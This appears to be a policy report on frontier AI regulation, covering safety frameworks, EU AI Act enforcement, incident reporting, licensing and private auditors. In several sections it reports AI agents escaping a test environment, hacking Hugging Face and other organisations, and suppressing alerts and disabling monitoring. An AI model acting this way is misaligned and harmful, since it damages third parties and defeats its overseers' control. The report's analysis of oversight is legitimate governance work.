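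ARI's own blueprint is among the more demanding proposals. Each covered developer would write a framework for five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks. During any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment. This reverses the usual rule that a company may carry on until a regulator proves it wrong, and it would make long disputes very expensive for the developer.

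### Principles or specific rules

A legislature can express a safety requirement as a rule or a principle. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, a rule that tells drivers in advance what they may do, with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a principle that drivers have to interpret for themselves. For frontier AI, a rule might require a particular test before release, while a principle might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

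Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage people to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A developer could similarly train its model to pass a prescribed safety test without making it safer. Principles are more adaptable and let companies look for better ways to comply, but they leave companies less certain of what is required and give officials more room to be arbitrary.

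A law can be more specific about some duties than others. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a requirement should be only as specific as people's understanding of the risk and of what behaviour reduces it allows. They also give some weight to the value of legal certainty and to how far companies' interests differ from the public's. They applied this test to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They concluded that a law could already list the kinds of information developers must report, but should describe safety frameworks only in general terms, because experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which dangerous abilities.

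One proposal is to begin mostly with principles and add rules as knowledge grows. In the meantime, regulators would supervise developers closely, perhaps by basing officials permanently in the developers' offices. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. By then the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, yet they still seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the military had developed it, whereas most expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies.

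The proposal depends heavily on a regulator being able to judge a developer's plan more easily than it can write detailed rules. This is plausible, as an inspector may spot a flaw in a security plan without being able to design a better one. But an agency with too few experts will miss the flaw, and a principle then leaves the company to decide what is safe. Schuett and colleagues recognise this danger and call for governments to build expertise urgently. They also concede that the conflict between companies' interests and the public's does not clearly favour principles or rules, since a company can exploit a loose principle or game a precise rule.

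Anthropic's trouble with its biological thresholds supports Schuett and colleagues' view that the science was too immature for many detailed rules. ARI, however, calls for a rules-based law and says that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text. The two positions still have much in common. ARI wants the regulator to base its standards on developers' practice and independent research and to update them regularly, which is roughly what Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to look like eventually. Both also want the government to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. They disagree mainly about how soon the government will know enough to write the standards down.

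SB 53 has a clear rule that large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but no principle that would let an official find the framework too weak, so it follows neither model.

### Developers that set their own standard

A company's duty to follow its own plan is only as strict as that plan, which the company can change. The best-documented example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since adopted similar ones.

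Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. The new version dropped that language. It recommended that the whole industry protect model weights against theft by states, but Anthropic no longer promised to do so alone. The company also dropped its commitment that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

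Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

The company and its defenders give several reasons for the change:

- If Anthropic slowed down while its competitors did not, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.
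- The ambiguous thresholds made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.
- The old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

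The point about honesty is persuasive, and it applies to any law that ties heavy duties to a company's own findings. The point about competitors is harder to assess, because a company has an interest in believing that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real and prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They add that the old promise allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. But they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also point out that the new reports still rely largely on the company's self-assessment.

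ARI makes the broader charge that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years. It gives no supporting details, so Anthropic's own account of its revision is much better evidence, though only for one company. The policy Anthropic revised was voluntary. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and the revision did not in itself break any law.

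The same thing could happen to a framework that a statute requires. A developer's framework might rule out releasing any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If a new model succeeded at 25%, the developer could raise the limit to 40% before releasing it. In California it would have to publish the new version and a justification, but it could then release the model without violating its framework. Under Article 55 the European Commission could still object that the developer had not adequately mitigated the risk. Under ARI's blueprint the release would be unlawful if the federal minimum stood at 20%, even if the developer's framework allowed it.

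ARI's common minimum holds every covered developer to the same standard. A rule that only forbade developers to weaken their own frameworks would penalize those with the most ambitious frameworks and teach new entrants to promise as little as possible. Under the common minimum, the regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science advanced, but could never lower the margin of safety. This is attractive in principle, but it assumes that someone can measure the margin well enough to tell whether a new method preserves it.

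A common minimum would also answer part of Anthropic's argument about competitors, because no company under the law could gain an advantage by dropping below it. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But an American minimum would not bind a foreign developer that stayed out of the American market, and Anthropic could still argue that such a competitor would take the lead.

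## Enforcement by public authorities

A minimum standard for safety achieves little if a company can profit by ignoring it. Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the authority catches the developer and makes it pay. A developer that considers only its own finances will obey the rule when

*pF* > *G*

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion can release a model early by skipping a required test. If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $300 million, so the developer still profits from skipping the test if the early release is worth more than that. To deter a developer that would gain $600 million, the authority would need a chance of detection above 40%, or a fine above $3 billion if the chance stayed at 20%.

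The formula simplifies the decision, because a company that breaks a safety rule may also lose customers, and a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe may hardly think about the fine. But the temptation to release early does worry regulators. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will sell products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

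When the harm is irreversible, an authority needs ways to intervene before it happens as well as fines, because fines make breaches rarer without preventing all of them. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2% chance per year of a breach that ends in catastrophe, and the threat of fines cuts this to 0.5%. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years falls from 87% to 39%. Such a reduction would be a success against price-fixing, but a 39% chance of catastrophe is still far too high.

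### What an authority must know to use its powers

A request for information requires the least knowledge from an authority, which has to know only that the developer exists and which duty it wants to check. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, a request to the developer of a general-purpose model must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. It must also warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. However, the answers can be no better than the company's own knowledge, which may be poor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

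Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets the European Commission evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and ask for the source code or for access through an API, which lets outside software use the model. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also provided for inspection of model weights and hosting infrastructure. To use this power well, officials must know which model to examine and which dangerous behaviour to look for, and they cannot pick out an unreleased model they have never heard of.

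To choose corrective measures, an authority must know what is wrong and what would fix it. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and foreign developers' representatives. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making a request. Developers can be fined for ignoring these requests.

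The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before using these powers, officials have to judge that the danger justifies the disruption. Mistakenly withdrawing a model that 10,000 businesses use would harm all of them, but waiting a month to withdraw a dangerous one may expose the public to an attack. Withdrawal cannot bring back published weights, and it is unclear whether it stops a laboratory from using the model internally.

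To impose a fine, an authority must prove what happened and who was at fault. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The $1.5 billion in the example is therefore the most the developer could pay, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when setting the amount.

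Personal liability requires evidence about individuals, such as who approved a release and what warnings they had read. It prevents managers from leaving shareholders to pay. If an executive will receive a $20 million bonus for an early release, a $1.5 billion fine on the company may cost the executive very little, but a ban from running companies would cost them far more than the bonus. Article 101 applies only to the developer, not to its managers. In the United States, the Florida Attorney General has asked a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians through reckless and wilful conduct. Personal liability may lead managers to avoid written warnings so that nobody can prove what they knew.

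### The European Commission's first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press notes. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The Commission had also appointed a lead scientific adviser, and its scientific panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time. A Commission regulation sets the procedure for evaluations and fines.

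The known formal steps against developers by December 2026 were all requests for information:

- In late August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.
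- On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. Virkkunen described questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These match the August topics, so the October news may have concerned the earlier requests.
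- On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it was still analysing the first answers.

Some news outlets described the October requests as an investigation. In November, Virkkunen said only that requests for information always come first and that opening an investigation was also possible. By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers. On 2 December it sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

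Four months is too soon to judge the Commission for not imposing fines, since a careful authority would begin with questions. But the Commission's second round of questions suggests that it still lacked basic facts about incidents from months earlier.

### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set much lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation, and New York raises it to $3 million for later ones. The penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

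For the developer in the example, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of yearly turnover, and it would take 1,500 such penalties to equal the European ceiling. A small fine can still deter breaches of a duty that is cheap to follow and easy to check. If a release report costs $100,000 to write and anybody can see that it is missing, a $1 million penalty is ample. The same penalty is far too small to enforce the duty to follow a safety framework when following it would delay a release worth $600 million and outsiders would probably never notice the breach.

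California's main case so far relies on older, more general law. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

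California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. The other remedies Bonta wants matter much more. He is asking a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. A court order can prevent the next breach. Losing the profits is a weak deterrent by itself, because at a 20% chance of detection, a company that loses only its gains when caught still keeps them four times out of five.

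### Incident reporting and the escaped agents

Because the law caps *F*, an authority that wants to deter large breaches has to raise *p*, the chance of finding them. Incident reporting is a good test of whether it can. An authority that does not hear about an agent that has broken into another company's computers probably will not hear about less obvious failures either.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, shows how much depends on that term. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

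- a person's death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, such as medical devices that contain AI, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. According to LawAI's analysis, the definition, read literally, does not cover the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights is publicly known. The definition also includes harm to property, but the Act appears to mean only physical objects.

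The Commission's guidelines lead to a different result because they treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. LawAI argues that "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement led to such a breach. This reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty, which is to inform the authority about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and "serious" remains undefined. LawAI points to signs that this case was serious, such as the agents' escape from isolation and the fact that about 700 of them joined the attack.

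The duty to report is also uncertain because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, before the intruders reached Hugging Face's systems, and LawAI considers it the more natural trigger for the duty. Once Sol brings the incident under the Act, a proper report has to include the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

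A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a broader view. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This would cover an escaped internal model. It would also leave a gap, because the security of the test environment matters most before an escape, when the Commission would not yet be applying the rules.

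OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but its record on two others is less reassuring. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June its agents breached an Australian government health portal. The table compares the three incidents. LawAI analyses the Hugging Face incident in detail, and the judgments on the other two are more tentative.

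| | Literal EU definition | Commission's guidelines | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Probably not covered: no physical damage | Probably covered: a serious attack in which a released model took part | Yes |
| **RubyGems** | Probably not covered | Unclear: was it "serious", and was the model on the EU market? | No |
| **Australian portal** | Probably not covered, since EU rights law would rarely protect Australian records | Unclear, for the same reasons | OpenAI has not said |

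These results are poor for a system meant to keep the authority informed. Virkkunen says that companies do send reports, but that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press. She adds that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

California's duty is narrower in some ways. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and LawAI finds that three of them require physical harm or a catastrophe. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can easily dispute. Public information also does not show whether the internal model in the Hugging Face incident exceeded the law's compute threshold.

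Even the reports California receives may contain little information. The developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. SB 53 does not let the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation. LawAI proposes requiring reports of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. This is a better trigger than an estimate of catastrophic risk because developers and officials can both check whether the event happened. LawAI would also cover near misses and smaller models and let officials compel records and testimony. Governor Newsom's administration has already ordered a review of the definition, and a rewritten FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

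### Giving developers a reason to report

A clear duty may still fail if reporting exposes a developer to a large fine. Let *F* be the fine for the breach that a report would reveal, *q* the chance that the authority finds out anyway, and *S* an extra fine for concealment. A developer that reports pays *F*. One that stays silent expects to pay *q*(*F* + *S*). Reporting is cheaper only when

*S* > *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*

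If *q* is 20%, the extra fine for failing to report must be more than four times the original fine, so a breach that would bring a $100 million fine needs an extra fine above $400 million. European law cannot always provide so large a fine, because the same ceiling applies to failing to report as to other breaches. If the original fine is already at the ceiling and the Commission can impose both fines in full, reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent only when *q* exceeds 50%.

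The alternative is to reduce the penalty for those who report their own violations. LawAI discusses a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where the law protects people from sanctions if they report incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but its contents can still lead to a fine. If silence carries no extra penalty and the chance of discovery is 20%, reporting is cheaper on average only if it reduces the fine by more than 80%.

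A complete safe harbour goes too far, because a developer could run careless tests and avoid punishment for each escape by reporting it. Protecting developers for a first incident, but imposing full fines if they fail to fix the cause, would keep most of the benefit. This would not help with incidents that the developer misses. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures addresses these. Without it, developers could avoid having incidents to report by not looking for them.

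### The White House Accord

The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains.

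The accord might raise *p* in the deterrence formula, because an outside auditor can find a breach that the government would miss. But it sets *F* at zero, apart from embarrassment and political pressure, so a signatory that would gain $600 million by ignoring its auditor risks no legal penalty under it. The accord also gives the government no power to demand documents, test a model or stop a release.

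Voluntary agreements have advantages. The companies could sign this one without waiting for Congress, and legislators may learn from it which controls are practical. States can also enforce such promises indirectly. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a similar claim. However, that risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

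US federal criminal law may already cover some incidents. LawAI sees a plausible argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking statute, to developers whose agents break into other companies' systems. Courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent, because Congress wrote the statute with human hackers in mind and perhaps no employee of the developer wanted the attack.

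### Staff, independence and foreign developers

Authorities need skilled staff to use the powers described above. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028. If a close evaluation takes five specialists three months, evaluating all of these models would take 60 specialists working full time for the year. They would have no time left for incidents, older models or the developers' replies. The Commission's scientific panel has 60 members, but they are independent advisers rather than full-time inspectors. An authority can evaluate only the most worrying models, but it needs good information to identify them.

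Public authorities struggle to hire specialists because frontier developers want the same people and can pay far more. An authority can borrow experts from universities or from the developers, but borrowing from developers increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. For example, an engineer who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to recommend withdrawing its model.

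The European Ombudsman is investigating the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Siemens was lobbying to weaken parts of the AI Act when the Commission appointed him. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that the inquiry concerns how the Commission handled possible conflicts of interest. The Commission replies that his report will be public. Snabe advises on industrial policy and does not enforce the Act, so the case raises concerns about the Commission's procedures but is weak evidence that industry has captured the AI Office.

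Governments can also become financially dependent on the companies they regulate. Investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped California turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI, which is evidence against simple regulatory capture, but the lawsuit does not show what the state would do if a court order threatened to drive the company elsewhere.

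The European Commission applies its rules to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Its August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the Commission, like an American state, would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in its territory. Foreign governments can also resist on a company's behalf. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. The Commission enforces both that law and the AI Act.

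Cooperation between regulators can close part of the gap. LawAI notes that the AI Act allows European regulators to share some incident information with their American counterparts. A European report about an escaped agent could lead to a court order in California, where the developer has its offices and staff. If a laboratory is in a country that refuses to cooperate, the authority can warn European businesses against the model and restrict its sale, but it cannot inspect the laboratory or stop the next training run.

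## Licences, registration and independent auditors

A regulator with too few specialists can require developers to contact it before they train or release a model, and it can let private organisations do some of the checking. Four arrangements do this. They differ in who must act before training or release, and in what happens if the decision goes against the developer.

| Arrangement | What has to happen | If an outsider has doubts about the model |
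|---|---|---|
| **Registration** | The developer tells the state about itself or its model | The developer may go ahead |
| **Audit** | A third party checks the developer | The developer gets a bad report, but may go ahead unless another rule forbids it |
| **Certification** | The developer passes a check and earns a legal benefit | The developer may go ahead without the benefit |
| **Licensing** | An authority gives permission | The developer has to wait |

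A requirement called registration can be a form of licensing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), lists pesticides among the products that American companies must register, but the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates a pesticide before it agrees to register it.

### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread widely. A fine after release may therefore come too late. The paper calls for safety standards, registration and some means of enforcing compliance, and considers licensing as one such means.

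Licensing and a power to halt dangerous models would both let the state act before harm occurs. But when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the developer can go ahead under a halting power, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait. Licensing therefore makes most sense where such uncertainty is common and mistakes are irreversible.

Reviewing a model before release also delays its benefits. If a review takes three months and the public would have gained $200 million a month from the model, the delay costs $600 million. If the worst outcome is a $10 billion accident, the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 6 percentage points. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is 0.06 points. This supports licensing for a few models that might cause a catastrophe, but not for AI in general. Delay can also make people less safe, for example if the model would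 have helped hospitals fix their software before attackers found the flaws.

Licensing may protect established companies too. A $20 million application is 0.04% of yearly turnover for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% of a start-up's $50 million in assets. Licensing only frontier models would deal with the cost, because they are so expensive to train that the application adds little, but established firms would still have the most influence over the standards. If the legislature lowered the threshold to cover cheap, dangerous models, the start-up would also need a licence.

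The objection that officials don't know enough to decide is harder to answer. Hadfield points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and test it using public science. Companies keep most of what they know about frontier models secret, and no established science predicts how the models will behave. Licensing could require developers to supply the evidence, as drug companies do, but drug regulators know which risks to look for and how to run a trial, whereas Hadfield describes current adversarial testing of AI models as largely ad hoc. Officials with poor tests may approve nearly everything, and a licence would then reassure the public without good reason. Until the tests improve, a licence could at least depend on things officials can judge, such as how well a developer protects its model weights.

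The legislature would also have to choose between licensing release and licensing training. A release licence would not have covered the internal model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. A training licence would have covered it, but officials would have to decide whether to grant one before the model existed, based only on the developer's plans, staff and security.

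### Registration before regulation

Hadfield would begin with registration, because a government cannot sensibly regulate models it knows nothing about. The scheme, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, works as follows:

1. A developer that wants to deploy an advanced model in a country enters it in a national register. It discloses the model's size, its training compute, the amount and sources of its data, the safety tests and what the developer knows about its abilities and risks.
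2. The government keeps this information confidential and employs experts to study it. The model does not have to pass any test.
3. Businesses that buy the model or its services must check that it is registered, much as employers check that a new employee may work in the country. A business that fails to check faces a penalty.
4. If the government discovers a serious enough danger, it suspends the registration and customers have to stop using the model.

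The duty on buyers is the cleverest part because it reaches foreign developers through their local customers. But it does nothing about criminals or about models that developers keep to themselves. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it runs only internally.

Because the scheme includes a power to suspend, registration amounts to a licence that the state grants automatically and can withdraw. A statute would therefore need to specify the grounds on which officials may withdraw it. Hadfield says little about these grounds.

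She also proposes a register for AI agents. If an agent orders goods for an online shop and never pays, the supplier has to know whom to sue. Company law solves a similar problem by requiring each company to name someone to accept legal papers. An agent's registration would name the person or company responsible for it. If the law allowed agents to own property and be sued themselves, the register would record the agent and its assets.

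### Regulatory markets

Registration tells officials what exists but not how to make it safe. For that, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a regulatory market, in which private regulators compete for developers' business under government supervision:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
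2. Private organisations apply for a licence to act as regulators. Each has to show that its methods will achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer covered by the law must hire one of them. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements and checks that its client meets them.
4. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government. One that fails to hire a regulator, or loses its good standing, faces penalties.
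5. The government monitors the private regulators and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fail to deliver the outcome.

Hadfield argues that a market for regulation would correct two faults in current practice. The first is that companies and industry bodies now largely decide how much risk is acceptable, which should be a public decision. The second is that there is too little investment in ways of testing and controlling models. A profitable market could attract money and engineers to that work.

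The nearest existing example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is good evidence that a state can supervise a private regulator. But it has no competitors, so it provides hardly any evidence about competition between private regulators, and the Commission approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes.

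### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise and oversee private bodies, and a developer could choose one of them to confirm that it met a heightened standard of care. Developers that met the standard would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. The bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

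Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and an advantage of a voluntary scheme is that developers will leave it if it becomes pointless. The scheme would focus on companies instead of individual models, like the law Ball proposed with Ramakrishnan.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much the protection would save it. If a developer expects to pay $80 million a year in misuse claims and certification costs $50 million, it will join. A developer that expects to pay only $10 million will not, even if its models are just as dangerous and its claims are low only because victims can't trace the harm. Developers with few assets also expect to pay little, so they have the same reason to stay out.

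The protection may also prevent victims from recovering their losses from the developer, for example when a customer uses a certified model to attack a hospital network. In the earlier inequality comparing the costs and benefits of a precaution, the developer's share of the harm, *s*, falls towards zero for this kind of misuse, so the private body's standard has to replace the threat of a lawsuit as the developer's reason to take precautions. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not obviously help a developer whose own agents escaped from a test and attacked somebody.

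### Auditors who depend on their clients

In both schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it, so a strict checker may lose its client to a lenient one. With only five to ten frontier AI firms in the United States, a private regulator might have two clients and lose half its income if one left.

Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share falls to zero if the government revokes its licence. She adds that public regulators also have conflicts of interest, since their officials may want jobs in industry and politicians control the agencies' budgets. She concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may be less likely.

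The reply holds only if the government can detect leniency. Let *B* be the extra yearly profit from being lenient, *V* the value of the licence and *q* the yearly chance that leniency will cost the regulator its licence. Being strict pays only when

*qV* > *B*

If leniency brings in $20 million a year and the licence is worth $200 million, the yearly chance of losing the licence, *q*, has to exceed 10% to deter leniency. That seems achievable for self-driving cars, where Hadfield suggests using accident rates as the outcome, because the figures arrive continually. It seems harder to achieve for catastrophes. Suppose leniency raises the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, and the government would learn of the leniency only from the disaster. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, a twentieth of the gain. To detect leniency sooner, the government would have to repeat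 some of the tests itself, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

Ball's scheme has the same weakness in a more serious form, because a dissatisfied developer can also leave altogether. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but they too depend on the government noticing. (He was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, when he wrote the paper, though he says the views are his own.)

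A legislature could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. This would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but it would also remove some of the benefits of competition, because developers could not choose cheaper or better ones.

### Audits and auditors in state law

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have yearly audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 did not pass that year. SB 813, in its 2025 form, resembled Ball's plan. The state would have designated private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have been better placed to defend lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have allowed the public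 to report misconduct.

Of the three measures, the Illinois one requires audits, AB 1405 would have given the state some control over who performs them, and SB 813 offered a reward for passing. If audits are mandatory but there are no rules for auditors, developers have an incentive to hire the most lenient one. A register of auditors, in turn, achieves little if nobody has to hire them. A bill published by the New York State Senate combines penalties for large developers with state rules for outside verifiers, and a state office would update those rules as the market changed.

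### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as those in the state laws do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, these developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

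The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license the IVOs. The draft authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Center could also pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

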